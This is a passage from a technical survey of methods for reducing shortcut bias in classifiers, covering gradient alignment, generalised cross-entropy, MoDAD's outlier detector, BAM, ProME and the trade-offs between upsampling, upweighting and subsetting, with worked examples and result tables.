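The counts also ignore how much each image changes the network. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delving into Identify-Emphasize Paradigm for Combating Unknown Bias*, measured this influence during training. For an example whose correct label the network gives probability p, the cross-entropy loss is −log p. The derivative of this loss with respect to the score of the correct class is p − 1, and the derivatives for the other classes are their probabilities, which add up to 1 − p. The sum of the absolute values, which Zhao and colleagues call the example's gradient contribution, is therefore

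g = 2 − 2p.

An image with p = 0.5 has a gradient contribution of 1, and an image with p = 0.99 has one of only 0.02. Suppose the network has memorised the 128 conflicting images in the BFFHQ batch and gives them p = 0.99, but gives the 32 aligned images p = 0.90. The conflicting images then contribute 128 × 0.02 = 2.56 in total, and the aligned images contribute 32 × 0.20 = 6.4. The aligned images supply 71% of the gradient contribution, although they make up only a fifth of the batch.

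Zhao and colleagues observed this shift on coloured digits when they multiplied the losses by fixed weights to balance the two kinds of example. Accuracy on a test set without the colour correlation rose steeply in the first few epochs and then declined. The network soon memorised the exceptions, so their gradient contributions fell below those of the aligned digits and the network gradually became biased again. Changing the fixed ratio did not prevent the decline.

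Their remedy, gradient alignment, recalculates the balance for every batch. It multiplies the loss of each aligned example by

r = Σ_conflicting (1 − p) / (γ Σ_aligned (1 − p)),

so that the conflicting examples as a whole contribute γ times as much as the aligned ones. As the network learns the exceptions, r falls and the aligned examples lose influence too. The table shows the accuracy of both methods at the best epoch and at the last one, in runs that used the true bias labels. Zhao and colleagues equalised the class sizes in Waterbirds and CelebA and averaged accuracy over the four groups.

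| Dataset | Fixed ratio: best | Fixed ratio: last | Gradient alignment: best | Gradient alignment: last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, ρ = 0.95 | 91.5% | 88.1% | 92.4% | 92.1% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, ρ = 0.995 | 33.4% | 28.5% | 33.9% | 32.8% |
| Waterbirds, ρ = 0.95 | 86.0% | 78.8% | 87.9% | 87.7% |
| CelebA, ρ = 0.99 | 90.7% | 82.8% | 92.3% | 91.8% |

At the best epoch, the fixed ratio and gradient alignment are within two points of each other. By the last epoch, the fixed ratio has lost between 3 and 8 points, while gradient alignment has lost no more than about one. A fixed ratio can therefore work nearly as well, but only if the developer knows when to stop training, which normally requires a validation set with bias labels.

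The difference is much larger when bias-conflicting examples are very scarce. With 60 bias-conflicting digits in the training set, ERM reached 18.3%, the fixed ratio 27.3% and gradient alignment 60.0%. BFFHQ has a similar number of bias-conflicting examples (96), though photographs of faces and a pretrained network may behave differently.

Zhao and colleagues set γ to 1.0 for the two-class datasets and 1.6 for the ten-class ones, and found on the coloured digits that any value between 1 and 2 worked about as well. The two-class value matches the 1:1 ratio derived from counting, but the ten-class value is far below the corresponding 9:1. The counting argument therefore shows how informative the shortcut is within a batch but doesn't identify the best training ratio.

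Another of their experiments suggests that overemphasising bias-conflicting examples hurts performance less than underemphasising them. They trained on the coloured digits for 100 epochs using only bias-conflicting examples, then for 100 epochs with gradient alignment, and reached 87.5%. Using only bias-aligned examples in the first phase gave 80.9%, and gradient alignment throughout gave 89.1%. MoDAD's 4:1 ratio also overemphasises bias-conflicting examples, but less severely. However, its starting network has already trained for a long time mostly on bias-aligned examples, and starting with those gave the worse result in this experiment.

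MoDAD uses a fixed ratio and processes each exception hundreds of times per epoch on BFFHQ, so the exceptions will probably lose influence in the same way as training goes on. The augmented copies should slow this loss, because they are harder to memorise than exact repeats. Pastore and colleagues evaluate the network after a fixed number of epochs rather than at its best epoch, so their reported accuracies already include any late decline.

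### Fine-tuning when there is no shortcut

A developer who doesn't know whether a dataset has a shortcut may apply MoDAD to a network that needs no debiasing. Pastore and colleagues tested this case by running both stages on the original CIFAR-10, without the added corruptions. Accuracy fell from 84.98% for ERM to 82.87%, with standard deviations of 0.35 and 0.47 points over three runs. They consider the drop small compared with the gains on biased data, but it means about 14% more errors.

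Some loss is unsurprising, because the identification step sets its threshold relative to the scores within each class, so it flags some images even when no shortcut exists. If it flagged 10% of an unbiased dataset, each flagged image would have 4 × 0.9/0.1 = 36 times the weight of an unflagged one. The flagged images would probably be difficult, atypical or mislabelled. Zhao and colleagues report that their own identification method tends to select hard examples when the data is unbiased. On digits with random colours, their full method scored 96.8%, compared with 97.8% for ERM and 95.1% for LfF.

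Emphasising hard examples does not always lower accuracy. Ciranni and colleagues also tested their method on the original CIFAR-10 and reached 84.16% accuracy, against 83.26% for ERM. They find the exceptions with a network trained on synthetic images, then train with group DRO instead of MoDAD's rebalanced batches, using the guesses as group labels. Their standard procedure flags a misclassified image only if its loss is more than three standard deviations above the average, so it probably selects far fewer images than MoDAD does. Because identification and training both differ from MoDAD's, it is unclear from this comparison whether the 4:1 batches caused MoDAD's loss of accuracy.

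## Finding the bias-conflicting examples without labels

JTT and MoDAD both have to guess which training images are bias-conflicting. The simplest method is to pick the images that a biased network misclassifies. This can miss bias-conflicting images that the network has memorised, and it also picks up ordinary images that are unclear, mislabelled or from a rare class. On Waterbirds, only 117 of the 257 images in JTT's error set are bias-conflicting, and the set misses 123 other bias-conflicting images.

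One way to get a cleaner signal is to use several networks. *A journey through model debiasing* (Pastore, 2025) describes a method that trains a committee of classifiers on random subsets of the data and weights each example by how much the classifiers agree on it. Most other methods use a single biased network. Some strengthen its bias so that it keeps misclassifying the bias-conflicting examples, others replace the check of whether it classified an image correctly with a graded measure of how unusual the image is, and MoDAD does both.

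### Generalised cross-entropy

Training with ordinary cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct class, tends to gradually reduce the network's bias. The gradient with respect to the correct class's score has size 1 − p, so it is largest for the examples the network gets most wrong. Once the network has learned the shortcut, many of these are examples where the shortcut fails.

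Generalised cross-entropy (GCE), the loss that MoDAD and LfF use for their biased networks, is

L_GCE = (1 − p^q) / q,

where q is a setting between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, the formula approaches −log p. At q = 1 it equals 1 − p. The derivative with respect to p is −p^(q−1), whereas for cross-entropy it is −1/p. Dividing one by the other gives p^q, so for any network weights θ

∂L_GCE/∂θ = p^q × ∂L_CE/∂θ.

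GCE thus multiplies each example's ordinary gradient by p^q, which is close to 1 when the network classifies the example confidently and correctly, and close to 0 when it gets the example badly wrong. The table shows the effect for q = 0.7.

| Probability of the correct label (p) | Cross-entropy gradient (1 − p) | Multiplier (p^0.7) | GCE gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
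| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.93 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

GCE gives confident examples more weight only relative to less confident ones, since an image with p = 0.99 has almost no gradient under either GCE or cross-entropy. Under cross-entropy, an image with p = 0.01 has about ten times the gradient of one with p = 0.90, but under GCE it has less than half. The effect reinforces itself because, early in training, the shortcut raises p for bias-aligned images and lowers it for bias-conflicting ones. This shrinks the gradients of the bias-conflicting images, so the network learns them slowly or not at all.

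GCE dates from 2018 and was originally a defence against wrong labels. When the network gives an example's label a very low probability, the label may be wrong, so GCE gives that example little influence. The labels of bias-conflicting images also get low probabilities, and the loss cannot distinguish the two cases. A detector that relies on GCE will therefore tend to pick up mislabelled images along with bias-conflicting ones.

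### MoDAD's detector

Pastore and colleagues train the identification network with GCE, sampling images so that each class appears equally often. For every training image, they then record the 128 outputs of the layer just before the final classification, which are the image's *features*. In a strongly biased network, images of a class that share the shortcut have similar features. A cat with the visual corruption that usually accompanies dogs has features more like those of the dogs, and far from those of most other cats.

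To find such outliers, MoDAD uses a one-class support vector machine (OCSVM), which learns the outline of a single cloud of points without needing examples of what lies outside it. The OCSVM gives a point x the score

s(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ) − β,

where the xᵢ are the points it was fitted on, and the weights αᵢ and the offset β are learned. K measures similarity. Pastore and colleagues use the radial basis function, K(x, xᵢ) = exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²), which equals 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Points in a dense part of the cloud get high scores, and isolated points get low ones.

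MoDAD fits a separate OCSVM for each class, because features that are typical of dogs may be very unusual for cats. It fits each one only on the images that the biased network classifies correctly. Most of these are bias-aligned, so the OCSVM learns what is normal from a sample with fewer bias-conflicting images. The OCSVM then scores all images of the class, including the misclassified ones.

The last step is to decide how low a score must be. For a class with N images, of which the biased network classifies C correctly, MoDAD sets the cut-off at the percentile

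π = 100 × ½ × (N − C) / N

of the class's scores and flags the images that do not exceed it. The share of images flagged is thus half the share misclassified. The network's mistakes determine how many images MoDAD flags, and the OCSVM determines which ones, so an image can be flagged even if the network classified it correctly.

The minus sign in this formula is an inference. Text versions of the paper have no operator between N and C, and Pastore's slides confirm only the two quantities, the factor of 0.5 and the use of a percentile. But subtraction is the only simple reading that works. A product would put the percentile above 100 for any class of realistic size. A sum would flag at least half of every class, but Pastore and colleagues introduced the cut-off to make flagging stricter.

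### A worked example for one class

Take an invented class of 1,000 images, 50 of them bias-conflicting. Suppose the biased network misclassifies 80 images, of which 44 are bias-conflicting and 36 are merely difficult. Then N = 1,000 and C = 920, and the cut-off is the percentile

π = 100 × ½ × 80/1,000 = 4.

MoDAD flags the 40 images with the lowest scores. If 36 of them are bias-conflicting, the result compares with the network's raw mistakes as follows:

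| | Images selected | Bias-conflicting | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All misclassified images | 80 | 44 | 55% | 88% | 0.68 |
| Flagged by MoDAD | 40 | 36 | 90% | 72% | 0.80 |

In this example, MoDAD misses more of the bias-conflicting images than the raw error set does, but it flags far fewer ordinary ones. Whether this is an improvement depends on the network's mistakes. If the network misclassified exactly the 50 bias-conflicting images, the raw error set would be perfect, but MoDAD would flag only 25 images, so its recall could not exceed 50% and its F1 score could not exceed 0.67. The factor of one half suits a network whose mistakes are roughly half bias-conflicting and half ordinary images. If the network has memorised the whole class, π = 0 and MoDAD flags essentially nothing, which is why the cut-off needs GCE or something like it.

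### How accurate the detector is

Pastore and colleagues report these F1 scores, averaged over the classes of each dataset:

| Dataset | Correlation level (ρ) | F1 | Standard deviation between classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.07 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.995 | 0.68 | 0.11 |
| Waterbirds | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.07 |
| BFFHQ | 0.995 | 0.75 | 0.05 |

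JTT's error set reaches an F1 score of 0.42 on Waterbirds, close to the 0.47 implied by Liu and colleagues' counts. MoDAD reaches 0.70, which is much better but still far from perfect. Flagging 5% of the images at random would score about 0.05 at ρ = 0.95.

The OCSVM can be replaced by other standard outlier detectors. Pastore and colleagues tried three on Corrupted CIFAR-10 with ρ = 0.95 and measured the test accuracy after fine-tuning:

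| Detector | How it finds outliers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| OCSVM | Low similarity to the points that define the class | 50.48% |
| Local outlier factor | Lower density than around neighbouring points | 49.10% |
| Isolation forest | Few random splits needed to separate the point from the rest | 44.95% |
| Robust covariance | Large distance from an ellipsoid fitted to the bulk of the points | 44.34% |

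All four detectors beat ERM's 39.88%, so the approach does not depend on the OCSVM. But switching from the OCSVM to robust covariance loses 6.1 points, more than half of MoDAD's gain over ERM. Pastore and colleagues call the detector's effect modest, which fits better at the two higher correlation levels, where they describe losses of only 2 to 3 points.

### How much debiasing depends on detection

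The choice of cut-off matters more than the choice of detector. An OCSVM's default cut-off is zero, which is the boundary it has learned. Pastore and colleagues compared this default with their own cut-off on Corrupted CIFAR-10, and ran the fine-tuning step with the true bias labels as well.

| Test accuracy | ρ = 0.95 | ρ = 0.98 | ρ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 39.88% | 30.37% | 21.43% |
| MoDAD, default cut-off | 37.88% | 30.80% | 23.21% |
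| MoDAD, custom cut-off | 50.48% | 41.27% | 27.26% |
| MoDAD, true labels | 53.84% | 45.47% | 35.98% |

With the default cut-off, MoDAD does worse than no debiasing at ρ = 0.95 and barely better at 0.98. This is because Pastore and colleagues set the OCSVM's contamination parameter, the share of fitted points that may fall outside the outline, to 0.5. The default cut-off therefore flags roughly half of the images that the network classified correctly, as well as most of those it got wrong. If it flags half of the training set, including every bias-conflicting image, then at ρ = 0.95 only 10% of the flagged images are bias-conflicting. Flagged images fill four fifths of each fine-tuning batch, so the batch is 8% bias-conflicting, hardly more than the 5% in the raw data. Most of the images repeated in fine-tuning are bias-aligned ones that are slightly unusual.

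With the custom cut-off, MoDAD achieves 76% of the improvement over ERM that true labels make possible at ρ = 0.95 and 72% at 0.98, but only 40% at 0.995, so imperfect detection does the most harm where exceptions are rarest. Better detection would help there, but even with true labels, accuracy at ρ = 0.995 is 18 points lower than at 0.95, because the network has only a tenth as many exceptions to learn from.

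JTT, by contrast, did worse with true labels than with its own imprecise error set on Waterbirds and CelebA, where the classes are unequal in size. The ten classes of Corrupted CIFAR-10 are about equal in size, so a flawed error set has no class imbalance to correct, and the set's precision probably matters more.

Swapping flags between the two methods gave similar results. According to Pastore, using MoDAD's flags in JTT's second stage raised accuracy on bias-conflicting examples by only about 1 point, apparently on Waterbirds. Using JTT's flags in MoDAD lowered that accuracy by 1.6 points on Waterbirds, but by 7.2 on BFFHQ. Improving F1 from 0.42 to 0.70 therefore seems to have made little difference to the final classifier on Waterbirds.

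### BAM: a variable that absorbs the hard cases

Bias Amplification (BAM) also strengthens the first network's bias, but without changing the loss function. Li, Liu and Hu (2023), in *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance*, give every training example its own learnable variable bᵢ, a list of numbers with one entry per class, and add it to the network's output during the first stage:

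R₁(θ, B) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ) + λbᵢ, yᵢ).

Here f_θ(xᵢ) is the network's list of class scores, and B is the set of all the variables, which start at zero. Gradient descent adjusts the network weights θ and the variables together. The coefficient λ controls how strongly the variables affect the output and is unrelated to the λ in JTT.

The network and each image's own variable both adjust to fit that image's label. The network learns bias-aligned images quickly, because thousands of them push its weights in the same direction, so their variables stay small. It learns bias-conflicting images more slowly, so their variables have time to grow until they account for the labels.

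Suppose the network gives a waterbird on land a score of 2 for "landbird" and 0 for "waterbird". The probability of the correct label is then 0.12, and the gradient for that label's score has size 0.88. If λbᵢ has grown to −1.5 for "landbird" and +1.5 for "waterbird", the combined scores are 0.5 and 1.5. The probability rises to 0.73 and the gradient falls to 0.27, although the network's own scores for the image have not changed.

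After T epochs, BAM discards the variables and collects every training example that the network misclassifies without them into an error set. The waterbird on land goes into this set because the network still predicts "landbird" without that image's variable. BAM then continues training the same network with the error set upsampled.

Li and colleagues plotted the learned variables on Waterbirds after 20 epochs. The variables were generally close to zero for bias-aligned images, while for bias-conflicting images they tended to favour the correct class and count against the other. The pattern also held for longer first stages and for λ from 0.5 to 100.

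The main practical benefit is that the length of the first stage matters less. The table gives the worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds after both stages. With λ = 0, the variables have no effect and the first stage is ERM.

| λ | T = 80 | T = 100 | T = 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.2% | 75.2% | 68.9% |
| 20 | 84.7% | 81.8% | 77.2% |
| 50 | 88.6% | 88.2% | 86.9% |
| 70 | 88.8% | 88.8% | 88.5% |

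Without the variables, 40 extra epochs lowered accuracy by 13 points, as one would expect if the network were memorising its exceptions. With λ = 70, they lowered it by 0.3 points. The advantage was smaller when Li and colleagues looked for the best result at each λ, which was 87.1% without the variables and between 88.6% and 90.2% with them. The variables therefore add perhaps 2 or 3 points for a developer who can tune T well, and much more for one who cannot.

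Tuning normally requires group labels on a validation set, even if identification does not. Li and colleagues instead propose stopping training when the validation accuracies of the classes are closest to each other, which requires only class labels. On Waterbirds this gave 89.1% worst-group accuracy, against 89.2% with group labels, and on CelebA it gave 80.1% against 83.5%. The rule can miss a biased classifier. If the groups were equal in size, a classifier that got 98% of the aligned images and 60% of the conflicting ones right in both classes would show no difference between classes. Li and colleagues did not encounter this problem in their experiments, where a smaller class difference generally went with higher worst-group accuracy.

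### Synthetic images and prototype margins

GCE and BAM both slow down memorisation, but the biased network still trains on the real exceptions. Diffusing DeBias (Ciranni and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by training the biased network only on generated images. It first trains a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to produce images of each class. Most real images in a class contain the shortcut, so most of the generated ones do too, and according to Pastore's slides, the generator can even exaggerate the correlation. Because the biased network never trains on the real exceptions, it cannot memorise them, however long it trains. A few generated images may still be bias-conflicting and teach the network something about the intended feature, but this effect is much weaker than that of memorising the real exceptions. The drawback is that diffusion models take a lot of computation to train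 and to sample from.

A method from August 2026 does without a separate biased network. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, argue that flags from a separate network reflect that network's features, which may not match those of the model being debiased. ProME takes its signal from the model itself after a short period of ordinary training. It averages the features of each class to get a *prototype* μ, then gives each example a margin:

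s(x; y) = cos(φ(x), μ_y) − max over c ≠ y of cos(φ(x), μ_c),

where φ(x) is the example's feature vector and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. A waterbird on land with a similarity of 0.55 to the waterbird prototype and 0.70 to the landbird prototype has a margin of −0.15. Wang and colleagues prove that low margins mark the bias-conflicting examples if the shortcut and the true feature are distinct enough in the model's features.

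ProME splits the training set at the median margin, so half of all examples count as low-margin. A flagged set that large would be nearly useless for MoDAD's fine-tuning, as the default cut-off showed. ProME can tolerate it because it does not upsample the low-margin half, but adds a penalty that discourages the model from using features whose relation to the label differs between the halves. At ρ = 0.95, if every exception had a low margin, the shortcut would give the right label for 90% of the low-margin half and 100% of the other, and the penalty acts on that difference.

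Compared with published methods that use the same group labels, ProME raised average worst-group accuracy from 83.9% to 87.0%. Some of this gain comes from steps other than identification, because ProME also fits a new final layer on validation data with group labels and uses those labels to choose among saved versions of the network. In a more direct test, Wang and colleagues varied only the source of the margins. Margins from the model's own training gave higher worst-group accuracy even before they fitted the new final layer.

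## Repeating rare examples, weighting their loss, or discarding common ones

JTT and MoDAD both train more often on the images they flagged (upsampling). They could instead multiply the loss on those images by a factor (upweighting), or discard unflagged images until the two groups are about equal in size (subsetting). Upsampling and upweighting are the same on average, but they can lead to different networks. Subsetting differs from both because it reduces the number of distinct images the network has to fit.

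### Equal averages, unequal noise

Let wᵢ be the weight of training example i, with the weights scaled to average 1, and let ∇ℓᵢ be the gradient of its loss. Upweighting draws every example with probability 1/n and multiplies its gradient by wᵢ. Upsampling draws example i with probability wᵢ/n and leaves its gradient alone. The expected gradients for one draw are:

Upweighting: Σᵢ (1/n) × wᵢ∇ℓᵢ

Upsampling: Σᵢ (wᵢ/n) × ∇ℓᵢ

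Repeating rare examples and weighting their loss give the same expected gradient. *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness* (2026), a study of a clinical model for heart failure, reports the same equivalence for groups and notes that people often treat the two methods as interchangeable. It also cites evidence that oversampling a rare outcome makes a model overestimate its risk. Because the gradients are equal in expectation, upweighting should have the same side effect.

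Upweighting and upsampling differ in the noise around the average gradient. The expected squared length of the gradient is Σᵢ (1/n) wᵢ²‖∇ℓᵢ‖² for upweighting and Σᵢ (1/n) wᵢ‖∇ℓᵢ‖² for upsampling, so an example with a weight of 10 contributes ten times as much under upweighting as under upsampling. Suppose all gradients are equally long and the weights give bias-conflicting examples half of the total influence. The expected squared length is then about 5 times as large under upweighting if these examples make up 5% of the data, and about 50 times as large if they make up 0.5%, as in BFFHQ. Upweighting on BFFHQ would also leave most batches of 64 without any bias-conflicting image, as in ERM, and each one that did appear would have a weight of 100.

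### How the noise can ruin a solution

An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why Resampling Outperforms Reweighting for Correcting Sampling Bias with Stochastic Gradients*, analyse a model with a single parameter θ and two groups of examples. Every example in a group has the same loss:

V₁(θ) = ½(θ + 1)² − ½ for θ ≤ 0, and 0 for θ > 0

V₂(θ) = 0 for θ ≤ 0, and ½(θ − 1)² − ½ for θ > 0

The first group should count for 40% and the second for 60%, so the objective is 0.4V₁ + 0.6V₂. It has one minimum at θ = −1, where it equals −0.2, and a lower one at θ = 1, where it equals −0.3. The second group makes up only 10% of the data, so upweighting must weight it by 0.6/0.1 = 6. The learning rate is 0.5.

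Near θ = 1, only the second group has a gradient, which equals θ − 1. Upsampling draws this group in 60% of steps, and each of these steps halves the distance to θ = 1. Upweighting draws it in only 10% of steps, but with six times the gradient, so the step is 0.5 × 6 = 3 times the distance. The parameter overshoots and ends up twice as far away on the other side. On average, one step multiplies the squared distance from θ = 1 by:

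Upsampling: 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (½)² = 0.55

Upweighting: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2)² = 1.30

Upsampling therefore settles at the better minimum, while upweighting moves away from it. If θ starts at 1.1 under upweighting, the next five draws from the second group take it to 0.8, 1.4, 0.2, 2.6 and −2.2. Below zero, only the first group has a gradient, and its weight is 0.44, so its steps are small and θ settles at −1.

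In this example, the stability conditions of An and colleagues limit the learning rate to 2 for upsampling and 2/6 for upweighting. A weight of 100 would lower the upweighting limit to 0.02. A small learning rate removes this instability, but upweighting can still fail. In a second example, with V-shaped losses and a learning rate of 0.12, upweighting started near the better minimum and ended at the worse one.

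They also found a difference on real data when they trained a small network to predict which bank customers would open a term deposit. Refusals outnumber acceptances by almost eight to one in this data. The area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the model ranks a random accepter above a random refuser, was 0.952 with upsampling, 0.931 with upweighting and 0.928 with neither.

This supports the choice of upsampling in JTT and MoDAD, though upsampling and upweighting may differ little in practice at moderate weights and low learning rates. When LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned large pretrained networks with weights of up to about 8 and a learning rate of 0.00001, the two methods behaved similarly.

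### Why weights fade once the network fits everything

Emphasis of either kind can wear off in a long run. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, start from a known result about linear classifiers. Suppose some straight boundary separates the two classes of training examples perfectly. The classifier's weight vector has a length r and a direction, and only the direction determines where the boundary lies. Let mᵢ be the distance of example i from the boundary. Once every example is on the correct side and r is large, the loss of example i is close to exp(−r mᵢ). Multiplying this loss by wᵢ gives

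wᵢ exp(−r mᵢ) = exp(−r [mᵢ − (log wᵢ)/r]).

The weight thus has the same effect as moving the example closer to the boundary by (log wᵢ)/r. For a weight of 100, that is 0.46 when r = 10 and 0.046 when r = 100. A longer weight vector always lowers the loss, so gradient descent keeps increasing r, and the effect of the example's weight shrinks towards zero. The examples nearest the boundary come to dominate the loss, and training converges to the boundary that maximises the smallest distance, which depends only on where the examples lie. The effect of upsampling fades in the same way, because a copy lies at the same point as the original.

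Byrd and Lipton tested whether the same happens in ordinary, nonlinear networks. They trained classifiers on 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs with class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, most weights had no clear effect on that number. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, but with extreme weights its predictions took over 100 epochs to settle.

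Some of the effect survived a penalty on large weights, and some also survived in a residual network with batch normalisation, a step that rescales the signals between layers. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, the usual networks in debiasing experiments, have batch normalisation, so the effect may not fade completely in them.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved for linear classifiers that weights change the speed of convergence but not the final boundary. Their upper bound on the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the number of steps, so going from 1,000 steps to 1,000,000 only halves the bound. The theory therefore doesn't rule out that weights affect the result of any run of realistic length.

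Sagawa and colleagues point out that when their linear model can fit every example, ERM and training with group weights converge to the same classifier. If ERM relies on a shortcut, the weighted version eventually does too.

### What discarding common examples changes

Subsetting avoids this problem because it changes which points the network has to fit. In their 2020 experiments on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues trained networks of different widths with the four groups weighted equally. The smallest network could not fit all the training data and had a worst-group error of 25.6%. The largest networks fitted all of it and had worst-group errors above 60%. When they instead cut every group to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of the training images, a large network had a worst-group error of 15.1% and about the same average error as the small weighted network (11.1% against 11.3%).

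The hypothesis that training favours the solution with the least memorising would explain why discarding common examples can help more than upweighting or upsampling rare ones. Suppose 10% of the birds in Waterbirds are hard to recognise. On the full training set, a network that relies on the bird must memorise about 480 images, while one that relies on the background must memorise only the 240 whose background doesn't match the bird. Cutting each group to 56 images leaves 224, of which about 22 show hard birds and 112 have mismatched backgrounds, so relying on the bird now requires less memorising. Upweighting and upsampling don't change the counts of 480 and 240, because a network that has memorised an image has also memorised its copies.

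Discarding common examples leaves less data to train on. A balanced subset of BFFHQ would contain only 192 images, since there are only 96 exceptions. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) examines a related trade-off for unequal classes when only the last layer of a network is trained. In its theoretical model, discarding examples from the larger class raises the number of features per training example, which makes the error on both classes much higher than with a weighted loss. The two methods perform equally only when examples vastly outnumber features. Discarding examples therefore helps when it removes the benefit of using a shortcut, but may do harm when the main problem is too little data.

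### Collapse in long class-balanced runs

LaBonte and colleagues compared the methods as ways to balance classes, not to emphasise bias-conflicting examples. They fine-tuned the image network ConvNeXt-V2 on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT on CivilComments. They trained without early stopping until the loss was close to zero, which on CelebA took about three times as many updates as usual.

On CelebA and CivilComments, upsampling and upweighting both raised worst-group accuracy at first, but as training continued it collapsed to a level no better than without balancing. The paper plots this decline but does not list the values. An earlier paper, *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023), gives a rough idea of the size. It reports 67.2% on CelebA and 61.4% on CivilComments for class-balanced training without early stopping,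 and lists 76.8% and 78.9% with early stopping. The early-stopped figures come from other papers, and on Waterbirds the order is reversed (81.9% without and 74.5% with), so early stopping is not the only difference between the two sets of results.

LaBonte and colleagues attribute the collapse to memorising the smallest group in the rare class, such as blond men in CelebA. Subsetting worked best on CelebA, where it discards only people who are not blond and so keeps every blond man. It did harm on Waterbirds because the larger class, landbirds, contains a small group of its own. The table shows roughly how many images remain. The mixture discards landbirds only until they outnumber waterbirds by two to one, then upsamples waterbirds to balance the batches.

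| Group | All data | Mixture, 2:1 | Subsetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,115 | 1,057 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 111 | 56 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 1,057 | 1,057 |

Subsetting balances the classes but leaves 95% of the images bias-aligned, and it discards more than two thirds of the landbirds on water. On Waterbirds, the 2:1 mixture had the best worst-group accuracy at 81.1%, with upsampling close behind at 79.9%. A 3:1 mixture was best on CivilComments, at 77.6%. On CelebA, subsetting was best at 74.1%, and a mixture made the collapse much milder but did not match subsetting. Choosing the method by worst-class accuracy, which requires no group labels, led to the same choices on all three datasets.

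The balancing method also affects whether larger networks help. LaBonte and colleagues found that with a suitable method, larger pretrained networks generally had higher worst-group accuracy. Among networks that fit every training example, the gain was as much as 12 points. The harm from size that Sagawa and colleagues found in 2020 therefore does not occur in all large networks.

### Does the collapse carry over to debiasing runs?

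Class balancing leaves the shortcut useful. In class-balanced CelebA batches, about 65% of the women and 11% of the men are blond, so a network can still classify most images by gender and memorise the blond men. Upsampling bias-conflicting examples weakens the correlation, and in MoDAD's two-class batches can even reverse it. The network then gains little from the shortcut as long as it still makes mistakes on the rare images. We therefore expect a smaller decline than with class balancing.

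The risk of memorising the rare images remains, and may be greater. Over 20 epochs of class-balanced training on CelebA, the sampler draws each image of a blond man about 67 times. MoDAD processes each flagged Waterbirds image about 2,000 times, mostly as augmented copies, but LaBonte and colleagues also used random flips and crops, which did not prevent the collapse.

However, MoDAD's runs are short. With one draw per training image in each epoch, fine-tuning on Waterbirds takes about 1,900 updates, compared with about 100,000 at the same initial learning rate in LaBonte and colleagues' CelebA run. MoDAD repeats its rare images more but updates the network far fewer times, and it is unclear which difference matters more.

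The closest evidence is an experiment by Zhao and colleagues, who weighted the loss on the true bias-conflicting examples by a fixed ratio. Performance fell by 3 to 8 points between the best epoch and the last. A drop of that size seems more likely for MoDAD than a complete collapse, although the experiment used loss weighting instead of resampling.

If ERM has already fitted every exception, repeating the exceptions also does little when fine-tuning the biased network. Their gradients are close to zero, so drawing them more often barely changes the updates. Byrd and Lipton found that weights have little effect in this state. JTT's second model has not yet fitted the exceptions, so repeating them can influence which features it learns first.

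### Choosing which examples to keep

Choosing a random subset of each group requires group labels. Several recent methods instead score each training example and use the score to decide whether to keep it, which can easily worsen bias. Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2025) found in *DROP* that existing dataset pruning methods can produce highly biased classifiers.

*The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested several scores and selection rules on ten datasets. One score, EL2N, measures how far a network's predicted probabilities are from the correct answer, so a high score means a hard example. The table gives worst-group accuracy after training on 40% of the data. All selection rules balanced the classes as far as possible, and only the group-balanced subset used shortcut labels.

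| Dataset | Random | Group-balanced | Hardest by EL2N | Easiest by EL2N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 58.2% | 83.3% | 74.6% | 30.2% |
| UrbanCars, object shortcut | 52.0% | 61.6% | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| CivilComments | 77.4% | 72.0% | 63.0% | 43.2% |
| MultiNLI | 60.5% | 57.6% | 46.0% | 46.0% |
| CelebA | 58.9% | 71.1% | 38.3% | 79.0% |

Keeping the hardest examples beat random selection on six of the ten datasets, including Waterbirds, but did much worse on CelebA, where keeping the easiest worked best. It also failed when the subsets were very small, even though these had the weakest correlation between shortcut and label. Dharmasiri and colleagues then built subsets with equal numbers of images from each group and varied only the images' difficulty. Taking the hardest images from each group gave similar or lower worst-group accuracy than taking random ones. The hardest images include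 mislabelled and very unusual ones, and leaving out the hardest 3% helped in several of the small subsets that had failed. A detector that flags only the most extreme images could therefore produce well-balanced batches that are still poor training data.

Other methods target the common examples that do the most harm. *Better than Balancing* uses data attribution, which estimates how each training example affects a model's predictions, to remove the examples that most strengthen reliance on the shortcut. Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, trace this reliance to a small number of examples in which the shortcut is easy to learn and the true feature is hard. One such image in Waterbirds would be a barely visible duck on an obvious lake.

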